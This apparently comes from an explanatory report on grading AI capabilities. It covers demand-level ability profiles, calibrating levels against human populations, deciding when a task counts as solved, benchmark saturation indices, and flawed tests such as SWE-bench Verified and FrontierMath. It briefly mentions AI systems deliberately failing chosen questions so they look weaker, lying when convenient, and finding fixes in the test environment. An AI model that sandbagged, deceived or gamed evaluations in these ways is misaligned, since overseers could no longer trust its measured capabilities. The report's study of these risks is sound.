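Suppose the question rates 2 for quantitative reasoning and no higher for anything else. A hypothetical system has an ability of 3.5 on that scale and a steepness of 1.2. Its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(1.2 × (2 − 3.5))), or about 86%.

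Suppose the question names the vaccine but leaves out the six-hour rule. The arithmetic is the same, but the system has to know how long that vaccine keeps, so the demand for knowledge of applied sciences rises to 4. If the system's ability there is only 3, with the same steepness, the chance of success falls to about 23%. Unlike a total score, the profile also explains the likely failure, because it shows that the system can do the arithmetic but probably doesn't know the rule.

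With the same numbers, the formula predicts that a system with an ability of 3.5 will succeed at least nine times in ten only on tasks up to about level 1.7.

### How well it predicts

Each curve covers only one ability, but most questions need several. For its predictions, the team therefore trained a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, for each of 15 language models, from the old Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. Each forest used the 18 demand levels and the guessing figure as inputs. The team compared the forests with two predictors that use the text of the question instead. One was a fine-tuned language model, and the other used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

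The table shows AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The figures are averages that give more weight to the more accurate language models.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
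| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks the demand levels only match the fine-tuned model, but they need much less computation: about four seconds of training on a laptop chip, against 300 hours on a graphics processor. They do better on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings become useless. The probabilities are also close to the real success rates, differing by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. A model's average score, which most people go by, has an AUROC of 0.5 for individual questions because it gives every question the same chance of success.

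The method works less well for the strongest models. For o1, the figure falls from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it falls only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute this to a shortage of very hard items. o1 got 84% of the whole collection right and still succeeded fairly often at level 5.

That shortage also affects the ability scores. To make every curve eventually fall, the team added an artificial point at level 20 where success is zero, and gave it half the total weight in the fit. This hardly matters for a weak model, because its success rate has already collapsed by level 5. But if a model does well at every level tested, the position of its curve depends a good deal on the artificial point. Scores above 5 are therefore partly based on an assumption, and models released since o1 are likely to have more such scores. The team proposes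 a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10, which would need new and much harder questions.

The profiles show why models differed in early 2025. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models such as o1 did better at logic and mathematics, at picking out relevant information, and at questions about other people's beliefs. The last result rests on only about 300 items, so it may not hold up.

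### Tying the levels to people

A level means more to most readers if they know how many people could reach it. Zhou and colleagues intended each step up their scales to make success about ten times rarer among people, but this was a rule of thumb based partly on how many people finish each stage of education. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to measure the size of the steps.

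They define the level of an item by the share p of the world's population that would get it right:

L = −log_B(p), which is the same as p = 1 / B^L

About one person in B^L succeeds at level L. If B is 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1 and one in a thousand at level 3. To find B for each scale, the team took questions that people had answered in five sources, including PISA and TIMSS (an international test of school mathematics and science). It rated the questions' demands with the 18 scales, plotted their difficulty for people against the rated level, and fitted a straight line. If the line has slope m, B is 10^m.

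The slopes turned out to be very different. The last column below follows from the formula.

| Scale | Fitted B | People who succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | no fall with level |
| Spatial reasoning | about 1 | no fall with level |

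Far fewer people would therefore match a system at level 3 for attention than one at level 3 for knowledge, although a chart of the original levels would show the two systems as equal. Romero and colleagues consider the steps of the knowledge scale well calibrated and see no need to change it, but the difference looks too large to ignore. At level 4, a B of 5.1 means about one person in 680, while the intended B of 10 means one in 10,000.

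A B of about 1 is a bigger problem because it means people did roughly as well on items rated high for comprehension as on items rated low. On this evidence, the levels don't track human difficulty at all. The team's answer is to move some levels down and find harder items for the top of the scale. On the scale for understanding other minds, people even did better at the higher levels, probably because there were too few examples.

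### Using a language model to stand in for the world

The share p is hard to determine because nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate it.

One PISA question gives a formula, n/P = 140, that links a man's steps per minute (n) to the length of his pace in metres (P). Bernard's pace is 0.80 metres, so he takes 112 steps a minute and walks 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. In the PISA sample, 19% answered correctly. The language model receives the question, the success rate and a description of the 15-year-olds who took the test, and must estimate how a random person anywhere in the world would do, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health.

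Suppose the model answers 8% (an invented figure). With B at 10, the question is at level 1.1, whereas the unadjusted 19% would have put it at level 0.7.

The team could not check such an estimate directly, so it tested an easier task. Models were given one subgroup's success rate, such as that of the younger test-takers, and had to predict the rate for everyone who took the same test. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, their predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the unadjusted subgroup rate. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse there, since the predictions had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates.

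The real job requires extrapolating from schoolchildren to a population that includes babies, people with dementia and adults who never went to school. That is also much harder than the test, which only required extrapolating from some test-takers to all of them. The language models have a Western bias, and the team found that the models' errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance. About three quarters of the people in the main ICAR sample lived in the United States, so the good result comes from the kind of population for which the models are probably most accurate.

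Errors matter most at the top of the scale. With B at 10, levels 3 and 4 correspond to success rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, so an average error of 3 percentage points is more than thirty times the gap between them. The error on very hard items may well be smaller, but the published checks don't show that anyone can tell these levels apart. For now, the fitted values are decent evidence that steps on different scales have different sizes, but not good enough to support a claim that a system outperforms all but one person in 10,000.

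### Adding a profile up

A capability profile grades several abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) combines such grades into one number. It compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each area counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

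GPT-5's total score does not show the most useful fact about it: it received full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. A system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store long-term memories. It would be of little use as an employee because it would have to relearn the job each day.

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework (Burnell and colleagues, 2026) also has ten areas: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. It proposes measuring where a system falls in the range of adult performance in each area, but doesn't add the scores into a total. The framework is a plan for testing and does not grade particular systems.

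The two lists also show how much an equally weighted total depends on how its designers divide capabilities into areas. Memory fills three of the ten areas in the first scheme, so it accounts for 30% of the total. The second scheme has one area for memory and one for social cognition, which has no area of its own in the first. If someone added up the second list with equal weights, a system with poor memory would lose far less than under the first.

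Percentages from different tests are not comparable either, and equal weights don't fix this. As Zhou and colleagues point out, 70% on a set of logic benchmarks doesn't indicate more ability than 50% on another set, because the second set may be harder.

### Matching profiles to jobs

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, an August report supported by the consulting firm Accenture, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) combine abilities according to what a job needs. They justify this by arguing that workers are poor judges of what an unfamiliar AI system can do but good judges of what their own work requires. A description of the work also goes out of date more slowly than an opinion about the technology.

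For the AI side, the team built its own set of 19,535 test items and had two language models rate each item's demands on 18 capabilities. It dropped two capabilities because the ratings disagreed too much, and merged the rest into eight groups because hard items tended to require many of them at once. The team tested six systems: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini. The OpenAI systems are all small models, so the results are weak evidence of how the two companies compare.

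For the work side, 410 employees in six kinds of job, from warehousing to programming, each picked from a list of 18 activities the five that mattered most in their role. For each activity they picked, they designed an imaginary robot helper by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most.

A suitability score then brings the two sides together. For capabilities with levels θ and importance weights w (which add up to 1), it is

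S = (Σ w × θ^p)^(1/p)

The number p controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1, the score is an ordinary weighted average. As p falls, weak capabilities count for more, until only the weakest one matters. Suppose an activity needs two capabilities equally, and one system has levels of 9 and 1 while another has 4 and 4. The first system scores higher under the ordinary average, 5 to 4. At p = 0, where the formula becomes a geometric mean, the second scores higher, 4 to 3. Prunty and colleagues used p = 0, and they say the choice depends on the intended use, since the data cannot determine it.

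All six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses. They were strongest in semantic memory (knowledge of facts), language and social cognition, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). The two Gemini 3 models stood out in planning and integrating information, but much less in knowledge.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second every time. Workers gave high weights to the same few capabilities for almost every activity, including planning, factual knowledge, working memory and language. The matching method therefore recommended the best model for nearly every activity, which is slightly disappointing. The order changed noticeably only among the other four systems, mainly for social activities. For instance, GPT-4o mini did relatively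 well at building rapport.

Research, administration and data analysis were the best candidates for AI when the team multiplied each activity's suitability by how important workers considered it. These rankings of activities are less secure than the rankings of systems. The team doesn't assume that a level 4 demand on one capability equals a level 4 on another, and an activity can score well partly because it draws on a scale with generous levels. This affects all systems similarly on a given activity, but it can change which activity ranks first. Population-calibrated levels could fix this if the estimates behind them were better.

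The scores are also not chances of success. Workers said how important each capability is, not how much of it the task demands. Language is important in both a routine email and a delicate negotiation, but the negotiation demands more skill. Workers may overlook capabilities they use without thinking. They seldom chose object permanence, where the systems were weakest, so the scores may overstate AI's ability to do jobs such as managing stock.

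The evidence for the method comes mostly from simulation. The team created 20 artificial systems with known profiles, generated their answers, and recovered the profiles well from those answers (a correlation of 0.92 for the pattern of strengths and weaknesses). But they used the same equations to generate and analyse the answers, so this shows only that the calculation works if its assumptions are true. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide where to run a trial, not to replace one. A trial would also cover the tools and external memory that many workplace systems have, which the study left out.

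### When to use measured scales

Measured scales are better for a map that has to keep up with new models, provided suitable questions exist. Running a model on a finished set of questions is largely automatic, and Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same profiles from a reduced set of 6,179 questions. The OECD's ratings, by contrast, seem not to have changed since November 2024. Unlike an OECD rating, a measured profile describes one named system. Users can also test the profile's predictions to find out how far to trust it.

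Levels assigned by experts are still needed where no good set of questions exists. The collection behind the 18 scales contains only text, and it excludes tasks that have several valid answers or require long writing. It therefore provides almost no evidence about robots and little about creative work or real conversation. An expert panel can at least give an opinion on these as of a stated date.

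Measurement still depends on expert judgement. People wrote the descriptions of the levels based on what is hard for people, but an AI system may solve the same problem in another way. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely on planning and models may rely more on familiar patterns. Faulty test questions can also distort a curve, just as they distort a plain score.

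A public scale also creates a risk of cheating. Zhou and colleagues warn that a company could use the descriptions to choose which questions its model should fail, so that a capable system looks believably weaker. A low measured level of a dangerous capability is therefore much less reliable if the developer ran the test itself.

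## Deciding when a task counts as solved

Checkers could count as solved from either 1994 or 2007. A personal online checklist of milestones towards AGI lists 1994 as the year AI beat people at the game. According to IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved* (2007), the champion Marion Tinsley beat the program Chinook in 1992 but had to withdraw from the 1994 rematch, so the 1994 date depends on an unfinished match. In 2007 the team behind Chinook proved how the game ends when neither side makes a mistake.

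Someone who asks when AI solved checkers could get two different dates, because "solved" can mean proving the outcome of perfect play or beating human players. It can also mean that a benchmark no longer separates the best systems, or that a system succeeds often enough to rely on. Some people use the word more loosely, for a single success or a large advance. These criteria are listed roughly from strictest to loosest, but the order in the middle depends on the task. For example, matching people is a low bar for a task that people often get wrong.

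### Mathematical proof

The strictest criterion is a proof that no better performance is possible. Checkers met it in 2007, when *Checkers Is Solved* announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and dozens of computers had worked on solving it almost continuously since 1989. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work, made the proof freely available for others to verify, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*.

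Researchers who study games use "solved" in three strengths:

- ultra-weakly solved: someone has proved what result perfect play gives, perhaps without finding out how to play perfectly
- weakly solved: someone has also found a strategy that secures this result from the starting position against any opponent
- strongly solved: someone has worked out the best play from every legal position

Checkers is weakly solved. A program that follows the proof cannot lose from the normal start, but the proof does not cover every position two careless players could reach. The University of Alberta (2007) announced that Schaeffer's team had needed only 19 of the game's three-move openings for the proof and would continue with the rest.

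A proof does not go out of date, and it needs no test set, success rate or comparison with people. But it requires exact rules and a definite result, which few tasks on a capability map have. Even in games the criterion is often too strict to be useful. Chess programs beat every human player, but nobody has solved chess by proof, so requiring proof would class chess as unsolved, along with folding laundry.

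### Matching people

For most tasks the obvious alternative is human parity, meaning that a system does as well as people do. But it is hard to decide which people to compare it with, and under what conditions. ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple spatial ideas such as "inside and outside", shows how much these choices can matter. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects.

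*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, with three test grids per puzzle, or 480 grids in all. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell designed the puzzles to be easy for people. Average human accuracy ranged from 83% to 97% across concepts, and was 91% overall according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023). The best competition program got 52% and GPT-4 got 25%.

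Two years later, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reported that only 73% of people's answers were correct. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.1%. A reader who saw only these headline figures might conclude that the 2023 baseline was wrong, or that a new group of people had done worse.

Neither seems to be the case. Beger and colleagues used unpublished data from the 2023 study instead of testing new people. They counted only each person's first attempt, whereas Moskvichev and colleagues counted a grid as solved if any of three guesses was right. This difference very probably explains most or all of the gap. The groups may also differ slightly, since the 2023 study recruited people through the online platforms Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and Beger and colleagues mention only Prolific.

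If the groups are the same, 27% of first attempts failed, and about two thirds of the people who failed found the answer on a later guess. Three independent guesses at 73% each would have given a 98% success rate, well above the actual 91%. So some people probably misread the rule and repeated the mistake, while others made slips they could correct. Moskvichev and colleagues did find many careless errors, such as an answer grid one row too large.

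| Study | Conditions | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Three guesses; AI reads the grids as text | 91% | 52% (competition program), 25% (GPT-4) |
| 2025 | One guess; AI reads the grids as text | 73% | 77.1% (o3) |
| 2025 | One guess; AI sees the grids as images | 73% | 29.2% (o3, using Python tools) |

With one guess each, o3 did better than people when it received the grids as text and far worse when it received them as images. People always saw images, so the text result compares a model reading rows of numbers with people looking at pictures. That comparison is fair for someone who only wants correct grids and can supply the inputs as text, but it is poor evidence that o3 could do what the people did. Beger and colleagues tested 2025 systems and no newer ones.

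Even equal scores can reflect different abilities. Beger and colleagues asked each system to state its rule as well as fill in the grid. About 27% of o3's correct text answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. On the puzzle about top and bottom objects, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. That rule fits all the examples, but it relies on arbitrary colour numbers and gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

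The human data in this comparison are incomplete because the 2023 study collected no rules for people's wrong answers, and about 19% of the rules for their correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. A score can also understate how often a model has grasped the intended idea. On images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids but filled in only 29.2% correctly.

### Which people, and on which problems

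The 91% baseline comes from a selected group of people. Moskvichev and colleagues started with 482 participants and kept 415, removing 55 who gave empty or nonsensical explanations and 12 more who failed at least two very simple puzzles used as attention checks. This was sensible, because a paid participant could finish sooner by pretending to fail than by trying. But it means the baseline describes attentive online workers, recruited in the United States and the United Kingdom. Most grids were attempted by only 8 to 14 people.

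A different sample of problems can move the baseline just as much. ConceptARC is an easier relative of ARC, a set of grid puzzles. An early estimate put human accuracy on ARC at 83.8%, but *H-ARC* (2024) reports that it came from only 40 puzzles. That study collected 15,744 attempts on all 800 public puzzles, and Beger and colleagues cite the resulting average for the public evaluation puzzles as 64%.

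A pre-release version of o3 scored 76% on ARC at its low-effort setting and 88% at its high-effort setting. Both scores beat a published human baseline of 64%, but only the high-effort score beats another published baseline of 83.8%. These comparisons are rough because o3 was tested on a separate set of 100 puzzles, which may differ in difficulty. Still, the low-effort score could support labeling ARC either "human level" or "below human level", depending on the baseline.

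Average performance is not always the right standard, since a system that helps the public may only need to do better than people do without it. Matching human performance also doesn't mean the result is good enough. If trained people get a job right 73% of the time, a system that matches them still gets it wrong 27% of the time.

### When a benchmark is saturated

Many tasks have no human baseline, so benchmark scores may have to serve instead. If the best systems all score about the same and nobody is improving, the task might be solved. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this idea. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated.

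The calculation compares the gap between the first and fifth systems with the amount of luck in their scores. A test is only a sample of possible questions, so a system's score would change somewhat with a different sample. For a score s on n questions, the usual estimate of this error is √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replace n with a smaller "effective size":

n_eff = n^0.5

The error calculation uses the square root of n, the number of questions, instead of n itself because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the error on the largest tests would be tiny, and almost any gap would look meaningful. The square root is a compromise that no statistical theory requires.

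If s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth best, the error of the gap between them is

E = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff)

The next step divides the gap by its error, and the last one turns the result into an index S between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / E

S = e^(−R²)

When the gap is small compared with the error, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. S falls to almost 0 as the gap grows to several times the error. Akhtar and colleagues label S values from 0.01 up to 0.3 as low saturation, values from 0.7 as high and values from 0.9 as very high.

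Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best system scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%. The effective size is 20. The error is √((0.0475 + 0.0651)/20), or about 7.5 percentage points, so the two-point gap gives an R of 0.27 and an S of 0.93. The table shows the same calculation for lower scores and for the full number of questions.

| First and fifth scores | Size used | Error of the gap | R | S |
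|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 93% | 20 | 7.5 points | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 30% and 28% | 20 | 14.3 points | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 95% and 93% | 400 | 1.7 points | 1.19 | 0.24 |
| 30% and 28% | 400 | 3.2 points | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The benchmark on which the best system fails 70% of the questions gets the higher index because s(1 − s) is largest at 50%, so scores nearer the middle have more error and the same two-point gap is less meaningful. The formula has no ceiling term to offset this. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, which puts the best system at the ceiling whether it scores 95% or 30%. They acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores and that such a task is not solved. The index therefore covers only the first half of their definition, and anyone mapping capabilities has to check separately how high the scores are.

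The choice of effective size matters even more. Setting it to all 400 questions lowers the index for the 95% and 93% systems from "very high" to "low". But the difference between the two systems is still not statistically significant at the usual 95% level, which requires an R above 1.96. A benchmark labelled "low" may therefore still be unable to distinguish its top systems.

The error formula also treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, but both systems answer the same ones. If they tend to get the same questions wrong, the true error of the gap between their scores is smaller than the calculated one, and comparing their answers question by question could separate systems that the index counts as tied.

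### What the saturation study found

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks for language models and found that 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent factors when the researchers analysed all the benchmarks' properties together.

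The other was size, as larger tests had lower saturation. Part of this result follows from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller error, a larger R and a lower S even if the scores stay the same. Building larger benchmarks is still practical advice, because they can detect smaller differences, but the result doesn't show that larger tests are harder for models to master.

Several popular remedies for saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to settle the matter. Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were no less saturated than those with fixed options, and this comparison is sounder because the groups were larger and similar in size (31 and 28). English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average.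 Benchmarks written by experts did seem to last longer than others of a similar age.

To test how much the results depend on the settings they chose, the researchers also compared the standard version, which uses five systems and the square root of n, with versions that change one setting at a time.

| Change to the standard version | Rank correlation | Benchmarks with the same label |
|---|---|---|
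| Top three systems in place of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Test size ignored (n_eff = 1) | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Full test size (n_eff = n) | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks barely changes, so the index is reasonable evidence that one benchmark is more saturated than another. But more than four in five benchmarks change label if the calculation uses the full number of questions, so the finding that about half are saturated depends heavily on the square root.

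Akhtar and colleagues say a task can count as solved when scores clearly saturate near the top of the scale and the benchmark tests the task well. If the benchmark tests it poorly, saturation doesn't support a claim about the task, because the systems may have mastered little beyond the benchmark's questions, or faulty questions may be holding the scores down. A system can also match human performance long before saturation, while the benchmark still separates it from its rivals.

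### How often it has to work

A reliability bar is the share of attempts that must succeed before a task counts as done. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate, show how much the choice of bar can change a result. On METR's original suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, which is almost eleven times shorter.

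METR gets these horizons from a logistic curve like the one Zhou and colleagues use, but with the logarithm of human working time in place of demand level. Two points determine such a curve, so the table extends it to stricter bars. The table also shows how many successes in a row are needed for 95% confidence that a system's true success rate is above each bar. This is the smallest k for which p^k is below 0.05, where p is the bar.

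| Reliability bar | Claude Opus 4.5's horizon | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 5 |
| 80% | 27 min | 14 |
| 90% | about 7 min (extrapolated) | 29 |
| 99% | about 7 seconds (extrapolated) | 299 |

The seven-second figure is not a reliable estimate, because the curve is a poor guide so far from the two measured points and failures on very short tasks may have other causes, such as an ambiguous instruction. But it does show that a long horizon at 50% is no evidence of near-perfect work on shorter tasks. The last column shows why solid evidence at 99% is scarce. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 jobs, so even a perfect score would show only that a system's true success rate is probably above 97%.

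Long jobs need high reliability because errors accumulate. If a job has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any error ruins the job, the chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish 99% of such jobs, a system would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time. A system that gets 99% of steps right at first, but catches and repairs half its errors, has an effective rate of 99.5% per step and finishes about 61% of the jobs.

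This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but often they are not. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) adds 1,600 new puzzles based on the 16 ConceptARC concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle instead of three. The best model tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.17%.

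If the model had a 63.48% chance of solving each grid independently, it would have solved all ten about 1% of the time. It actually did so more than twenty times as often, so the failures cluster. The model seems to have the full rule for some puzzles and only a partial rule, or none, for others. This is better for a user than random failure, if the user can tell the two groups apart.

Mondorf and colleagues also reviewed each puzzle by hand to check whether it had a consistent rule that a solver could infer from the examples. For 68.88% of the puzzles, every test grid was solved by at least one model, so most of the puzzles the model left incomplete were probably solvable. The researchers tested only models with public weights, so the strongest commercial systems may do better.

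How accurate a system must be before a task counts as solved depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily someone can spot it. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can get useful help from a system that is right half the time. An office that uses a 99% accurate system to pay 1,000 invoices a month without checking them would make about ten wrong payments each month. Anyone who maps capabilities with a single grade per task therefore has to specify which use the grade applies to.

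### One demonstration

The web checklist that dates checkers to 1994 uses a much looser rule. A milestone gets a tick, with a year and a credit, when there is a public example of an AI system or robot achieving it. Haircutting has a tick dated 2020 because a robot has cut a person's hair. The tick does not depend on how many haircuts went wrong or whether another robot could do the same.

One of its 2026 ticks is for finishing an unfamiliar computer job of several hours with little supervision. In the same year, the best system on OSWorld 2.0 finished only about a fifth of the benchmark's long jobs. Both results can be true because a system that fails four times in five still produces plenty of successes, and people are more likely to publish those than the failures.

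One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, by the 95% standard used in the table above. If the developer tried many times and showed only the best run, the rate could be far lower. A demonstration does prove that a machine can do the task, which is worth recording on a map when people had doubted it. It is also enough to support some claims about behaviour. For the checklist item "AI that lies if convenient", one well-documented case shows that a system can do this, but not how often it does.

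### Solving as making progress

*Working List of Hard Problems in AI* uses the loosest sense of "solve", though the list was never meant for grading. Manyika compiled its ten problems for AI2050, an initiative he co-chairs with Eric Schmidt. The problems range from the scientific limits of current AI to what it means to be human once AI is very capable. On the list's page, which AI2050 last updated in June 2023, "solve" includes making "dramatic advances", or enough progress to stay well ahead of problems that change as AI does.

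This definition is sensible for a research programme because one of the ten problems, the "continually evolving" set of safety and security failings in AI systems, can't be solved permanently. Attackers find new methods and developers release new systems, so the most anyone can do is keep ahead. Such a problem can also become unsolved again even if no system gets worse.

The definition is too generous for a capability map. Whether a task is solved depends on how far its score still has to go, not on how fast it is rising. The rise on ConceptARC from GPT-4's 25% to o3's 77.1% was surely a dramatic advance, even allowing for the different number of guesses, but o3 still got more than a fifth of the grids wrong.

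### A working rule for the three grades

A rule for most tasks has to do without a proof, and it should not let one lucky run or a worn-out test decide the grade. A task counts as solved when one named system meets three conditions on a sound test:

- It reaches a reliability bar that the mapmaker set before looking at the scores. Where no particular use dictates the bar, 90% is a reasonable default, with 99% or more for work that nobody will check.
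- It does at least as well as a described group of people who had the same problems, the same number of attempts and the same form of input. If no such baseline exists, the entry has to say so.
- It gets there on the first attempt, unless the real task allows retries and someone can recognise a correct answer.

The grade "still exceptionally hard" continues to cover both low, flat scores and tasks without a sound test. The conditions make the other two grades more exact:

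- near-solved: the system meets all the conditions but one, or misses the bar by a few points, and someone can say what the remaining failures have in common
- approaching solution: the system is clearly short of the bar, but at least two dated scores on the same test, under the same scoring rule, show a rate of improvement that would reach it within a stated time, such as two years

The 90% default is a judgement, and anyone mapping capabilities for a specific use should replace it. Saturation does not raise a grade. A task on which the top systems have stayed tied at 30% is still exceptionally hard, while a tie at 95% on a good test earns "near-solved" or better because the score is high. A published demonstration belongs in the entry as a dated note, but it doesn't change the grade until somebody measures a success rate.

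Suppose, for example, that the new ConceptARC puzzles count as solved when a model gets 90% of test grids correct on the first attempt, with the grids given as text. Qwen3.5-27B scored 63.48%, while Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model from the same developer, scored 10.50%. If progress continued at anything like this rate, the next generation or two would reach 90%, so the grade as of 2026 is "approaching solution". This grade is tentative because it relies on two models from one developer, and the puzzles have no human baseline yet. If the criterion instead required all ten grids to be correct, the starting score would be 23.17%, much further from the threshold.

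## Checking the test results behind a grade

The conditions for "solved" depend on a sound test, but in 2026 several of the best-known AI tests turned out to have serious faults. Before relying on a published score, anyone grading a capability should check the test's questions, whether the model had seen them before, the harness, the scoring rule and who reported the result.

### Faulty questions

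SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, has 500 problems, and a system can't see the tests its fixes must pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI picked because its o3 model did not solve them consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws.

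In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, requiring details the bug report didn't specify. One set of tests for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

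OpenAI found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. A solver that fails all 82 but solves the rest would score about 84%. This ceiling is rough because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the 500 problems.

The best scores are now far above it. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of 1 September 2026. That is 485 of the 500 problems, so Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones.

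A strong model may still solve a flawed problem by guessing from the surrounding code what the hidden tests require, remembering the original fix, or finding that fix somewhere in the test environment. OpenAI has some evidence that GPT-5.2 remembered fixes. It solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, including one from the web framework Django whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. The problem statement doesn't explicitly ask for this parameter, but GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1.

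A programmer who had read Django's release notes would have the same advantage, so the advantage need not come from memorizing the test. But it won't help anyone fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

The 97.0% score is still informative despite the flawed problems. Opus 5 failed only 15 problems, so it passed at least 403 (96%) of the 418 that OpenAI did not flag. The bigger doubt is whether those 418 problems were in its training data.

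OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions and counted 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249 (34.1%).

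Some of these flaws raise scores instead of lowering them. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The tests for about another 25% could reject good work, which puts the ceiling near 75%. The best reported score was already higher, at 80.3%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about one person's audit of the whole set, puts the unsolvable share at 15–24%, close to that 25%.

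Mathematics tests also contain errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard original problems, most of them private, that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new version of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, so 38% had been faulty.

FrontierMath gives one point for a correct final answer and no partial credit, so a grading error can turn a correct solution into a failure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a January case in which a grader error denied credit to GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2. On a 50-problem test, each problem is worth about two percentage points. Epoch re-graded the answers and later gave the corrected set its own version number, so anyone mapping capabilities can state which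 version a score comes from.

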